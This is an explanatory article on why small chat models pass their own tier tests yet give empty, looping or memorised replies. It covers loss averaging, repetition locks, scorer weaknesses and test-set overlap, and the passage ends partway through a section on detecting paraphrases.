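# Why small language models pass their own tests and fail in conversation, and how to test them better

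## What does it mean for a model to pass its tests and still be broken?

A small language model is a neural network that generates text and has between 10 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One person or a small team can afford to train, adapt or run one. Developers often build such a model in stages and write a graded test for each stage, such as one for definitions, one for arithmetic and one for greetings. These are called tier tests, and the suite is green when all of them currently pass. Sometimes a developer with a green suite opens a chat window, types a greeting, and gets nonsense back. The model has passed its tests but is still broken for the developer's intended purpose. How this can happen depends on how the model produces text and what the tests measure.

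### How a small chat model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of ordinary text to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no particular practice at answering anyone. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on conversations. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that a conversation is still one long sequence of tokens. Special control tokens mark where each speaker starts and stops.

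*slm-pipeline-151m* (alpharomercoma) documents the training of a model with 151 million parameters. Pre-training on 8.26 billion tokens of educational web text took a little over seven hours. A middle stage added 1.68 billion tokens of mathematics, code and dialogue. Fine-tuning made two passes over 449,023 conversations, and two short stages then adjusted the replies, first with pairs of better and worse answers and then with automatically checked maths problems. The whole process took 20 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes Andrej Karpathy's 561-million-parameter model of the same name, which costs about $100 to train, and links to an "almost coherent" conversation with it.

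The usual gauge of progress during training is the loss. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Lower is better. Perplexity, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, is the exponential of that average. After pre-training, alpharomercoma's model had a perplexity of 20.85 on held-out data, which is text that the developer keeps out of training. Roughly, the model was as unsure at each step as if it had to pick evenly among 21 tokens. Fine-tuning on conversations pushed the figure up to 25.11. The developer does not count this as damage, since the held-out text came from the web and the model was by then specialising in dialogue. A loss always describes some particular text.

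In the formula, each prediction also starts from the correct preceding tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. If the model would have got the fifth token wrong, it still receives the correct one before predicting the sixth. This method, called teacher forcing, is fast because the complete text exists beforehand and, as the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, the model can compute the losses for many positions together.

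### How the model replies

In a conversation there is no correct text to lean on. The model produces one token, adds it to the input, and goes again, so every token after the first depends on the model's own earlier output. This is free-running generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the difference with a single mark. Let r be the correct reply and r̂ the model's own:

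- teacher forcing scores p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁);
- free-running generation draws r̂ᵢ from p(· | prompt, r̂₁, …, r̂ᵢ₋₁).

Training and generation should be considered separately because each can fail in its own way. A model may predict well from correct text but make mistakes when it continues from its own output. It's also possible that teacher-forced training, in which the model learns to predict each token from the correct preceding text, never produced an accurate predictor in the first place.

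A decoding method then chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after the least likely tokens are removed. The Columbia University lecture notes *Lec 10* recommend greedy decoding as a default to try, but its drawback is that it normally gives the same reply on every run. Generation ends when the model produces its end token, which closes a reply, or when it reaches a length limit. If the first token it produces is the end token, the reply is empty.

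Before a chat model can reply, software has to convert the conversation into text using the model's chat template, the markers and layout used in fine-tuning. Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Hugging Face describes two such models, one that uses markers around each user message and another that uses a label for each speaker, and warns that the wrong control tokens make performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

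A test adds two more parts. The harness feeds test inputs to the model and collects the output. The scorer, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether the output passes.

### What tier tests are for

Training a model on a new skill can badly damage an old one. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four customer-support skills in sequence: sorting messages by intent, answering questions from help articles, summarising dialogues and writing chatbot responses. A copy trained only on intent sorting got 99.5% of test messages right, but the copy trained on all four skills got only 25.9% right. When the researchers reversed the order, intent sorting came last and scored 98.9%, while chatbot responses came first and scored 27.4 on a word-overlap measure, against 42.3 for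 a copy trained only on that skill. LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, preserved more of the earlier skills, but intent sorting still scored only 78.6% in the original order.

A developer who tested intent sorting only once, at the end of its own stage, would record a pass and miss that the model later lost the ability. That is why the practice is to re-run every earlier tier of tests after every later stage. The 151-million-parameter model lost a skill in a similar way. Its middle stage taught it to put a fixed mark before the final answer to a maths problem, and it did so 90% of the time. Fine-tuning cut that to 5.5%, because only 2,733 of the 455,483 conversations in the dialogue data contained the mark. The last stage raised it to 98.5%.

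An update can raise a model's average score while making it fail some questions it used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) study these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one of their examples, the old model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one named the howler monkey. In each of five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the new version failed between 10 and 17 of the HumanEval programming problems that the old version had solved. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 problems. A tier test should therefore record the result for each question. alpharomercoma's harness stored only totals, and the developer concedes that this rules out any paired comparison afterwards.

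*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls tests of this kind regression evals. Its advice is about agents built on much larger models. According to this advice, regression evals check whether a system still handles everything it used to, and they should pass nearly 100% of the time. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate. Nearly all the tests in a healthy set of tier tests should therefore pass.

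The trouble starts when people infer that a model can converse because it passes every tier. At the end of training, the model in the maths example produced the mark 98.5% of the time but solved only 1.5% of 200 problems. A tier called "maths answers" that looked only for the mark would have passed, and its name would have suggested that the model could solve the problems. On a larger scale, the forum thread *How can a small language model learn open conversation?* describes a model that learned some twenty training stages quickly and with very low loss, but whose open conversation stayed unstable.

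### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a small model and five tiers. Everything in this table is invented.

| Tier | What a pass requires | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The reply contains the dictionary sentence for the word | 198 of 200 |
| Arithmetic | The reply contains the right number | 100 of 100 |
| Greetings | The model gives a friendly reply a higher probability than a rude one | 50 of 50 |
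| Recall | The reply contains a fact from the prompt | 99 of 100 |
| True or false | The first word of the reply is correct | 149 of 150 |

That makes 596 passes out of 600, or 99.3%. The developer then opens the chat window and has a conversation, which is also invented. The developer types, "Hey, how's your morning going?" The model replies, "Morning is the part of the day before noon." The developer types, "Ha, true. But how are you?" The model repeats its first reply word for word. The developer types, "You just told me that," and the model repeats the definition over and over until it reaches the length limit.

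The transcript is consistent with the table. The greetings tier compared the probabilities of two finished replies without having the model write its own. No tier contained a second turn. The reply about morning would pass the definitions tier, and so would the looping version, because both contain the dictionary sentence.

The table shows that the scorer gives the model an average score close to 1 when the model answers the test inputs inside the harness. A claim about conversation depends on how a sensible reader would, on average, judge the chat program's replies to the messages and histories that real users produce. Another 600 test questions of the same kind would measure the first average more precisely but would not change the gap between the two.

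A second reason to discount the 99.3% is that the developer probably kept training until the tiers passed. If, to use made-up figures, 98% of models that can converse pass a suite and 90% of those that cannot also pass, then someone who gave this model a 20% chance of being able to converse should raise that to only about 21% after a pass. A failure would be much more informative, lowering the estimate to about 5%.

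### When a pass does support a claim about conversation

Psychologists met this problem long ago when testing things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how far a score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language models. For a small chat model, construct validity depends on four conditions.

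1. The model generates the output as it does in use. That means free-running, with the same decoding method and length limit as in the chat program. A low loss cannot stand in for this: the first release of *alpha-60m-chat*, by ajaxdavis, a model with 58 million parameters, had a held-out loss of 1.64 and gave empty replies to 92 of 100 test prompts. Default settings can mislead too. The library in Hugging Face's *Text generation* decodes greedily and stops after 20 tokens unless the model's configuration or the user sets something else, so a harness that keeps those defaults will miss a loop that starts at token thirty.

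2. The inputs resemble what users will send. They should cover the range of things people type (content validity, in Bean and colleagues' vocabulary) under something like real circumstances (ecological validity), which for a chat model includes earlier turns. They should also be untried inputs: messages that played no part in training, in writing the tests or in choosing between versions of the model, and that are not light rewordings of ones that did. Held-out data meets only the first of those requirements. Professional researchers often fall short here as well. Of the 445 published benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions solely from whatever datasets were easy to get.

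3. The program under test is the program in use. This covers the template, any hidden instructions, the handling of history and the version of the model. Changing only the style of the prompt, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, moved Mistral-7B from 50.1% to 72.4% on a set of science questions. Llama-2-7B hardly moved at all (43.5% and 42.8%), so a developer cannot assume that the effect will be small, or large, for a new model.

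4. The scorer rejects bad replies. This is harder than it sounds, because one idea has many correct wordings, and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings agree are language models themselves. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Most people sidestep it with something mechanical: 81.3% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used exact matching for at least part of the score. Scorers can be too harsh, of course. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a far larger model, went from 42% to 95% on one benchmark after staff fixed the grading and the tasks and loosened the software around the model. For a green suite the worry runs the other way, and a cheap check is to hand the scorer an empty reply, a looping one and an irrelevant definition, and see whether it fails all three.

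A pass that meets all four conditions still covers only a sample of prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many were tested. If a pass misses one of the conditions, the model could still produce almost any conversation, including the six lines above.

The following sections discuss failures of these conditions in turn. Much of the evidence on the smallest models comes from developers' accounts of their own projects, often a single training run they chose to write up, sometimes because it went wrong. These accounts can show how the failure happens but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the small models that passed their tests and also talked well.

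## How can a model with low loss give empty or looping replies?

The loss is an average over many tokens, so one bad token in the wrong place can ruin a whole reply while barely changing the loss.

### What the loss averages over

When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they often compute the loss only on the assistant's replies. If A is the set of token positions in those replies, including the end tokens, and |A| is the number of positions, then

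L = −(1/|A|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in A.

Every position has the same weight, 1/|A|, whether it holds the first word of a reply or the ninetieth. Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

Users judge whole replies, though. Suppose each token is acceptable with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A 100-token reply is then free of errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such replies would contain at least one error.

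If errors aren't independent, the error rate alone doesn't determine how many replies are error-free. At an error rate of 1%, 100-token replies contain an average of one error each. No reply would be error-free if each contained exactly one error, but 99% would be if all the errors fell in the same 1% of replies.

The independence assumption also ignores that, in free-running generation, one error can make later errors more likely. Teacher forcing gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, a problem researchers call exposure bias. Raschka points out that small mistakes can compound in this way even when the one-step loss is low. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 10% after the first error. Then 37% of replies are still free of errors, but the average number of errors per reply rises from 1 to about 4.3. A teacher-forced test would still show a 1% error rate, because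 it replaces each mistake with the correct token before the model continues.

A developer also cannot work out the 0.99 from the loss. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to each token in the recorded reply. A loss of 1.64 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.19 on the recorded token, but this does not mean that the model is wrong 81% of the time, because other tokens might have served just as well.

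### How the end token can win

Suppose a model predicts 100-token answers well, and 60% of the probability at the first position is then moved to the end token, leaving every other token with 0.4 of its original probability. The loss at that position rises by −ln 0.4, about 0.92 nats, but the mean loss over 100 positions rises by only about 0.009. Greedy decoding now gives an empty reply every time, because no other first token can have a probability above 0.4. Plain sampling would give an empty reply 60% of the time.

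An end-token probability well below 0.6 is often enough to produce an empty reply, because many openings suit a greeting and they split the remaining probability. If five openings have 0.16 each and the end token has 0.20, greedy decoding picks the end token and returns an empty reply, but this raises the mean loss by only about 0.002 nats.

The same thing happens with whole replies. If 1,000 equally good replies share 99% of the probability, each has about 0.1%, and an empty reply with the remaining 1% is ten times as probable as any of them. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the general argument: the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so the most probable text is empty unless the probability of each length grows as fast. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model's most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences they gave it,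 a figure that *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports alongside newer results. With Alpaca and Guanaco, two models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompts whose most probable reply was empty were generally open-ended. Greedy decoding does not search over whole replies, so these findings do not directly predict its output. But they suggest that a model may not answer small talk, where almost any reply would be fine.

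### The Alpha 60M case

ajaxdavis's first chat release of Alpha 60M, with its held-out loss of 1.64 and 92 empty replies out of 100, had this problem. On the model card on Hugging Face, the developer reports 57,688,576 parameters, all of them finite and nonzero after 30,322 training steps. The exported copy agreed with the original: the most probable token matched in both comparisons, and the raw scores differed by less than 0.00001.

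The developer then tested the model on a sealed set of 100 chat prompts and 200 factual questions. A sealed set is a set of test inputs fixed in advance and kept out of training and development until a decision is due. With greedy decoding, 92 of the 100 chat replies were empty, six were loops, and two were unusable fragments.

The table gives the results for the base model, this first chat release and a later corrective release. Figures are out of 100 replies unless marked otherwise.

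| Measure | Base model | First chat release | Corrective release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonempty | 99 | 8 | 70 |
| Ended with the end token | 0 | 94 | 56 |
| Nonempty and properly ended | 0 | 2 | 55 |
| Slipped into the user's role | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition loops | 99 | 6 | 31 |
| Mean share of repeated four-token runs | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Factual questions answered exactly | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

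An empty reply does well on several of these measures. It contains only the end token, so it ends properly, can't slip into the user's role and repeats nothing. The first chat release would therefore have scored high on tier tests called "stops", "stays in role" and "avoids repetition", with a large improvement over the base model on stopping and repetition.

The developer caught the failure because they had already set a release gate, a set of conditions that a model must meet before people use it. At least 95 of the 100 replies had to pass a structural check, which an empty reply fails. No reply could loop or score above 0.20 on repetition. Two replies passed the structural check. In a separate blinded review, all 100 replies failed, including those two.

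In a later version of the card, ajaxdavis traces the empty replies partly to the averaging described above. Tokens in the middle of long answers dominated the training signal, so the loss could be low even when the end token was the most likely first token. The software also contributed by adding a space after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The fine-tuning data had never included a separate space there. The figure of 92 therefore reflects both the model and its software, and it is unclear how many replies the model alone would have left empty.

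For the corrective release, the developer fixed the space, went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on 33,113 conversations. The new weighting counted each conversation equally, the first four tokens of an answer eight times and the end token twice. In a 100-token answer, the first token carries about 6% of the weight instead of 1%, so the fault in the worked example would add about 0.057 nats to the loss instead of 0.009.

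The developer, ajaxdavis, also had saved copies of the model write replies to help choose between them. The copy from step 2,000 had the lowest held-out loss, 1.68, but it failed to stop on two development prompts and its worst case of repetition was much more severe. ajaxdavis released the copy from step 1,200 instead.

On the 100 sealed prompts, 55 of its replies were nonempty and ended properly, and 31 were over the loop threshold. The project's page, *Alpha answers now. The difficult part is what it says*, still lists the quality gate as failed. The totals also imply a new cause for the remaining empty replies. Only 56 replies ended with the end token, and 55 of those were nonempty, so at most one of the 30 empty replies can have stopped immediately. The others continued without producing visible text, as would happen if the model produced only blank characters.

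Some replies were good. For example, when asked how its day was going, the model replied that it was going well and returned the question. Its reply to a question about what "the plan is held together with string" implies was empty, because it only repeated the statement.

### Why a model gets stuck repeating itself

The base model looped on 99 of 100 prompts before any chat training. Its card, *alpha 60m base*, lists an average held-out loss of 3.14 on web text, finite parameters and a successful export. That loss isn't comparable to the chat model's 1.64, because the two were measured on different kinds of text.

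Repetition is an old problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared generated text with human text and concluded that choosing the most probable continuation is the wrong aim for open-ended writing. It proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, which samples only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

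Once a sentence has appeared a few times in a row, a language model gives a very high probability to its appearing again. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about a cemetery, whose token probabilities quickly approach their maximum as the copies pile up. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can still escape. Let the loop have L tokens, and let qₗ be the probability that the decoding method picks the loop's token at position l. The loop survives one more copy with probability

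Q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L,

and it survives several more copies with the product of their Qs. If a 20-token sentence has q = 0.99 throughout, it survives one more copy 82% of the time and ten more copies 13% of the time, so plain sampling would probably break out soon.

With top-p at a threshold of 0.9, however, the loop's token reaches the threshold on its own, so the method discards every other token and q becomes exactly 1. Chen and Wang call this a lock. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to prevent degenerate text, but it can make a loop permanent once it has started. Greedy decoding locks even more easily, since the loop's token only has to be more probable than each other token.

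Chen and Wang measured this on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding them up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short passage. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were still locked over the last ten copies, while none were under plain sampling. But models can also ruin a reply by looping without being locked. With no tokens discarded and the randomness reduced to a common setting, two models still looped to the length limit in 53 and 40 of 360 attempts at structured output, such as tables and lists. With their default settings, they did so in 59 and 54 attempts.

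Looping also depended on the kind of prompt. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prose prompts but 21% of the structured ones, and Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of the prose prompts and 16% of the structured ones. A tier test with only prose questions would have missed Qwen's loops.

Many chat programs penalise repeated tokens to prevent loops. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a loop locks in. Under top-p 0.9, subtracting 2 from the token's raw score moves that point from 0.9 to 0.985, and many loops exceed that. A penalty that keeps growing with each copy lets the model escape. When they added one to DRY, a popular anti-repetition method, the number of runs that looped to the length limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 structured generations. However, DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points,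 since a derivation has to repeat expressions. A developer who adds a penalty to stop loops therefore needs to rerun the earlier tiers with it on.

It is less clear why some models fall into loops more readily than others. Repetition in the training text is part of the answer. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as fine-tuning data improved and models grew, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking. But training text can't be the whole explanation. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started models from random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token given only the last two, and counted how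 often the model got stuck repeating a single token. Four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters got stuck from 37% to 80% of starts, while three GPT-Neo models trained on the same collection of text never exceeded about 5%. Models in a chat see more than two tokens, and even a few tokens of earlier context can change the results greatly, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would loop in use.

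### What perplexity can miss

Perplexity has the same averaging problem as the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves how severe the problem can be for transformers, the design behind most language models, with the usual ways of encoding token positions. The proof uses the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s.

1. Take a string that the model copies correctly and confidently, and assume that it would go on doing so however long the string became.
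2. Flip one bit. In a long enough string, this changes only a tiny fraction of the input.
3. An earlier theorem guarantees that such a small change barely alters the model's output probabilities.
4. Given the changed string, the model therefore still writes the original one, which is wrong.
5. At every position but one, the right answer has almost the same probability as before. The loss at the remaining position has a fixed upper limit, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

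Step 5 repeats the end-token arithmetic with a longer answer. If the model is fully certain of the original string, the logarithm of its perplexity on the string it gets wrong approaches zero, which is a perfect score. Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, using a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one. The theorem proves that such inputs exist but does not estimate how often a user would type one.

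Loss also depends on a model's confidence, so choosing the model with the lower loss can mean choosing the less accurate one, even when there is only a single answer to score. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its mean loss is 0.50 nats. Another model is right 85% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its mean loss is 0.70 nats, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats.

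How often this matters in practice seems to depend on the inputs. Veličković and colleagues saved a copy of a model every 100 steps while training it to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, lower loss was strongly associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

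Some researchers instead have the model write text and measure how well another model predicts it. This measure, called generative perplexity, gives better (lower) scores to looping text. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four text generators that needed no training. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order, then starts again. On a standard collection of web text, it scored 19.6, while an ordinary trained transformer scored 35.3. Only one of the twelve trained models scored better than the list, with 19.3. On a collection of news sentences, a 64-token list scored 29.4, better than every trained model and the real news text, which scored 56.9.

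The reason is visible in the mathematics. If G is the distribution of generated texts and R the scoring model, the logarithm of generative perplexity is, up to division by length,

H(G) + D(G‖R),

where H(G) measures the variety of the generated texts and D(G‖R) their distance from what R would write. A generator can improve its score by getting closer to R, or just by writing less varied text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show that small changes in a model's randomness setting are enough to reverse the ranking of competing methods. By their formula, a drop of 0.3 nats in variety cuts generative perplexity by 26% with no gain in closeness. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each text as a safeguard, but the 400-token list passes that check easily, since it uses 400 different tokens.

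### Where loss is a good guide

Ordinary held-out perplexity doesn't have this flaw. As Franca and Tong point out, the test text is the same for every model, so its variety is constant and a lower score means a closer fit to that text. This is the main argument for continuing to use loss to compare training runs, and the evidence for it in pre-training is good.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares runs that differ in model size and in how they stretch a limited supply of text. The average benchmark results of all the runs fall on a single curve when plotted against held-out loss per byte of text. For small models, loss may even be a better measure than benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. All seven alternatives to the baseline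 improved on its average accuracy of 41.0%, but the most accurate, at 43.3%, had only the third-lowest loss. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy, and individual benchmarks were too noisy to rank the methods finely. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters: benchmarks mostly favor the same choices as loss, but with much more scatter.

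Loss and task performance don't always improve together. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that in models trained on chemical notation, pre-training loss kept falling with scale while results on later tasks varied widely. The paper suggests testing candidate models on a small sample of the actual task.

A developer can therefore reasonably use loss to choose between pre-training runs that share a tokeniser and a held-out text resembling the intended use. The benchmarks in these studies measure skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, often by comparing the probabilities of answers supplied in advance, but not whether a fine-tuned model will answer a greeting. ajaxdavis's copies from steps 1,200 and 2,000 came from the same run and were tested on the same held-out conversations, so their losses were about as comparable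 as losses can be, yet the copy with the lower loss was worse in conversation.

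## What happens when test questions resemble the training data?

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the test questions or very similar ones. Passing then shows that the model can repeat its training data, but most users will type things that aren't in that data.

Test questions can overlap with the training data to different degrees. Suppose the training data contain the question "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" Each test question in this table overlaps with it, and the overlap gets harder to spot further down.

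| Kind of overlap | Test question |
|---|---|
| Identical item | Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? |
| Rewording | Bob gets 2 of Alice's 5 apples. How many does she have left? |
| Same template, new words | Omar has 61 apples and gives 17 to Lena. How many remain? |
| Same author's habits | Nina has 4 pens and lends 1 to Carl. How many does she keep? |

The question about pens uses a different template from the training question, but both have two first names, two numbers and a subtraction because the same person wrote them. A model that always subtracted the smaller number from the larger would get all four right, but it would fail on a question that needs addition, such as one where Alice buys three more apples.

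### Why a random split does not remove the overlap

Developers often generate questions with a program, train on most of them and keep a random tenth for testing. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, use the apple question to illustrate such a program. The template is "{name1} has n apples and gives k to {name2}. How many remain?", where n and k are whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 questions from it and trains on 9,000. Three of the remaining questions might be:

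- Omar has 61 apples and gives 17 to Lena. How many remain?
- Ruth has 8 apples and gives 3 to Ivan. How many remain?
- Lena has 90 apples and gives 45 to Ruth. How many remain?

Apart from the names and numbers, all three test questions match 9,000 training questions word for word, yet a search for identical questions may find none of the three in the training data. The program can choose from only 4,851 pairs of n and k. If it picks them evenly, about 84% of the test questions share both numbers, and therefore the answer, with a training question.

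Adding templates doesn't help if the questions are still split randomly between training and test. Even with only five questions per template, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of the other four questions from a test question's template is in the training data.

The remedy is to divide the templates before generating any text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained mostly on synthetic text. Its developers sorted their templates, stock phrases and invented organisations into four separate groups before generating the training and test texts, and made sure that no item in one group paraphrased an item in another.

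*Refnd* (2026) measured how much a random split can distort test results in another field, predicting how well short protein chains kill microbes. With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values, compared with 0.599 for a simple linear model. A split that kept most of the similar chains on the same side lowered these to 0.575 and 0.553. With a stricter split, the linear model did slightly better, so the random split had made the wrong model look better.

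### Small models that know only their training questions

*DEVLOG #3* describes fine-tuning a 17-million-parameter model on about 48 handwritten question-and-answer pairs covering trivia, sums, jokes and greetings. Over 400 steps, the loss on the answers fell from 12.3 to 0.02, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.98 on each correct token. The model then answered every question from those pairs word for word and produced "slop" for anything else. It would have passed a tier test made from the same pairs. The developer blames both the model's size and the number of examples, but didn't change either one alone.

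Stv120 reports in *Devlog #6* that another hobby model responded properly to "Hello." but not to "Hello" without the full stop. It also returned nothing for "What is EArth?", because the misspelt word wasn't in its vocabulary. The developer retrained it on a much larger set of everyday dialogues, and it still gave wrong answers. These are one person's observations from typing into the program, but a greetings tier copied from the training text, with its full stops, would not have revealed the punctuation problem.

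Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested rewording more systematically in their BabyLM workshop paper, *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*. They pre-trained a model with fewer than 28 million parameters on Simple English Wikipedia until its training loss was about 0.1. The model could complete three articles from their exact openings, but not from lightly reworded ones. They then had ChatGPT-5 reword the openings of 100 articles in three ways each, and fine-tuned the model on two of the three versions.

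The paper's introduction reports a test with only five articles per set. The model completed three of five from the third rewording and three of five from the original opening. With so few articles, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In a larger test in the same paper, judged by ChatGPT-5, the model completed all 200 training examples but only 42 of the 100 articles from the third rewording. Even this was easier than answering a new question, because the text the model had to produce was always in its training data. Some completions that counted as matches also ran on into nonsense.

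These cases don't show whether the models had learned anything beyond the wording. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by pre-training models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. They then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording. No model solved more than 0.04% of either version in the results they list, which go up to 316 copies.

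The same experiment suggests an easy check for memorised answers. Switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling roughly halved the scores of models with few copies of the test in their training data, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model has to reproduce a memorised solution token by token, so sampling one wrong token can stop it from reproducing the rest.

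### When training and test questions share an author

Overlap can raise a score even if the training data contains no test question or rewording of one. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which a search model must find another version of a given maths problem among 117,088 documents. A language model had written the correct documents from one fixed prompt. The researchers trained two copies of a 600-million-parameter search model on 6,145 examples each. A different company's language model wrote the first copy's examples using the benchmark's own prompt, and a computer-algebra program generated the second copy's.

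The copy trained with the benchmark's prompt put the correct document first 62% of the time, compared with 17% for the other copy. Leaked questions explained only about 1 point of that 45-point gap. Training on examples written from unrelated prompts recovered 22 to 30 points, so the general style of text that language models write accounted for much of the advantage. The lead shrank to under 10 points on problems that people had published in two languages, and both copies did worse there than the same model before any of this training, which scored 85%.

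That was a search model, but many developers of small chat models are in a similar position because they use one chatbot to write both their training conversations and their tier tests. Checking for copied questions would not reveal the problem.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a related effect in text-generating models. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, about as high as on the half used in training. In a more realistic mixture, the 10,000 training examples included four versions of each rewritten problem. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unused half than copies trained without the rewrites.

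It is hard to tell how much of this was real learning. Olmo 3's scores on a second set of mystery stories stayed flat, but they were close to chance, so they are weak evidence. Rewritten logic puzzles gave almost no benefit. Rewritten programming problems raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like a skill that carries over.

### How to search for overlap

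The simplest search finds only identical text. It counts "hello" and "Hello." as different unless the developer first removes punctuation and converts the text to lowercase.

A more common method looks for shared runs of n words, known as n-grams. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Take this 25-word question:

"A baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each, sells forty rolls before noon and gives five to neighbours. How many rolls are left?"

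A text of W words contains W − 12 runs of 13 words, so this one has 13. Changing "before noon" to "by noon" replaces the thirteenth word, which is in every one of those runs, so the two versions share none of them and the search finds no overlap. A search for runs of eight words would still find overlap, since 10 of the 18 are unchanged. A thorough rewording would remove those matches too.

Short messages are a bigger problem for chat models. "Hey, how's your morning going?" has five words, so it contains no run of eight or 13 words. Unless the software has a special rule for short texts, it would miss an identical copy of that greeting.

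Averaging can also hide copies. *CHIMERA* (2026) compares its synthetic training questions with two benchmarks. For each training question, it finds the test question with the largest share of runs in common, then averages these shares over the training set. The averages were zero or nearly zero, and the paper concludes that leaked questions are unlikely to explain its gains. But in a set of 10,000 training questions, one exact copy of a test question would add only 0.0001 to such an average, so developers should read the closest matches.

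Searches for exact runs of text are still worth doing because they find a lot. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text used for pre-training and flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Anyone who pre-trains on web text, or starts from a model pre-trained on it, should assume that the text included some published test questions.

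Finding paraphrases requires some measure of meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

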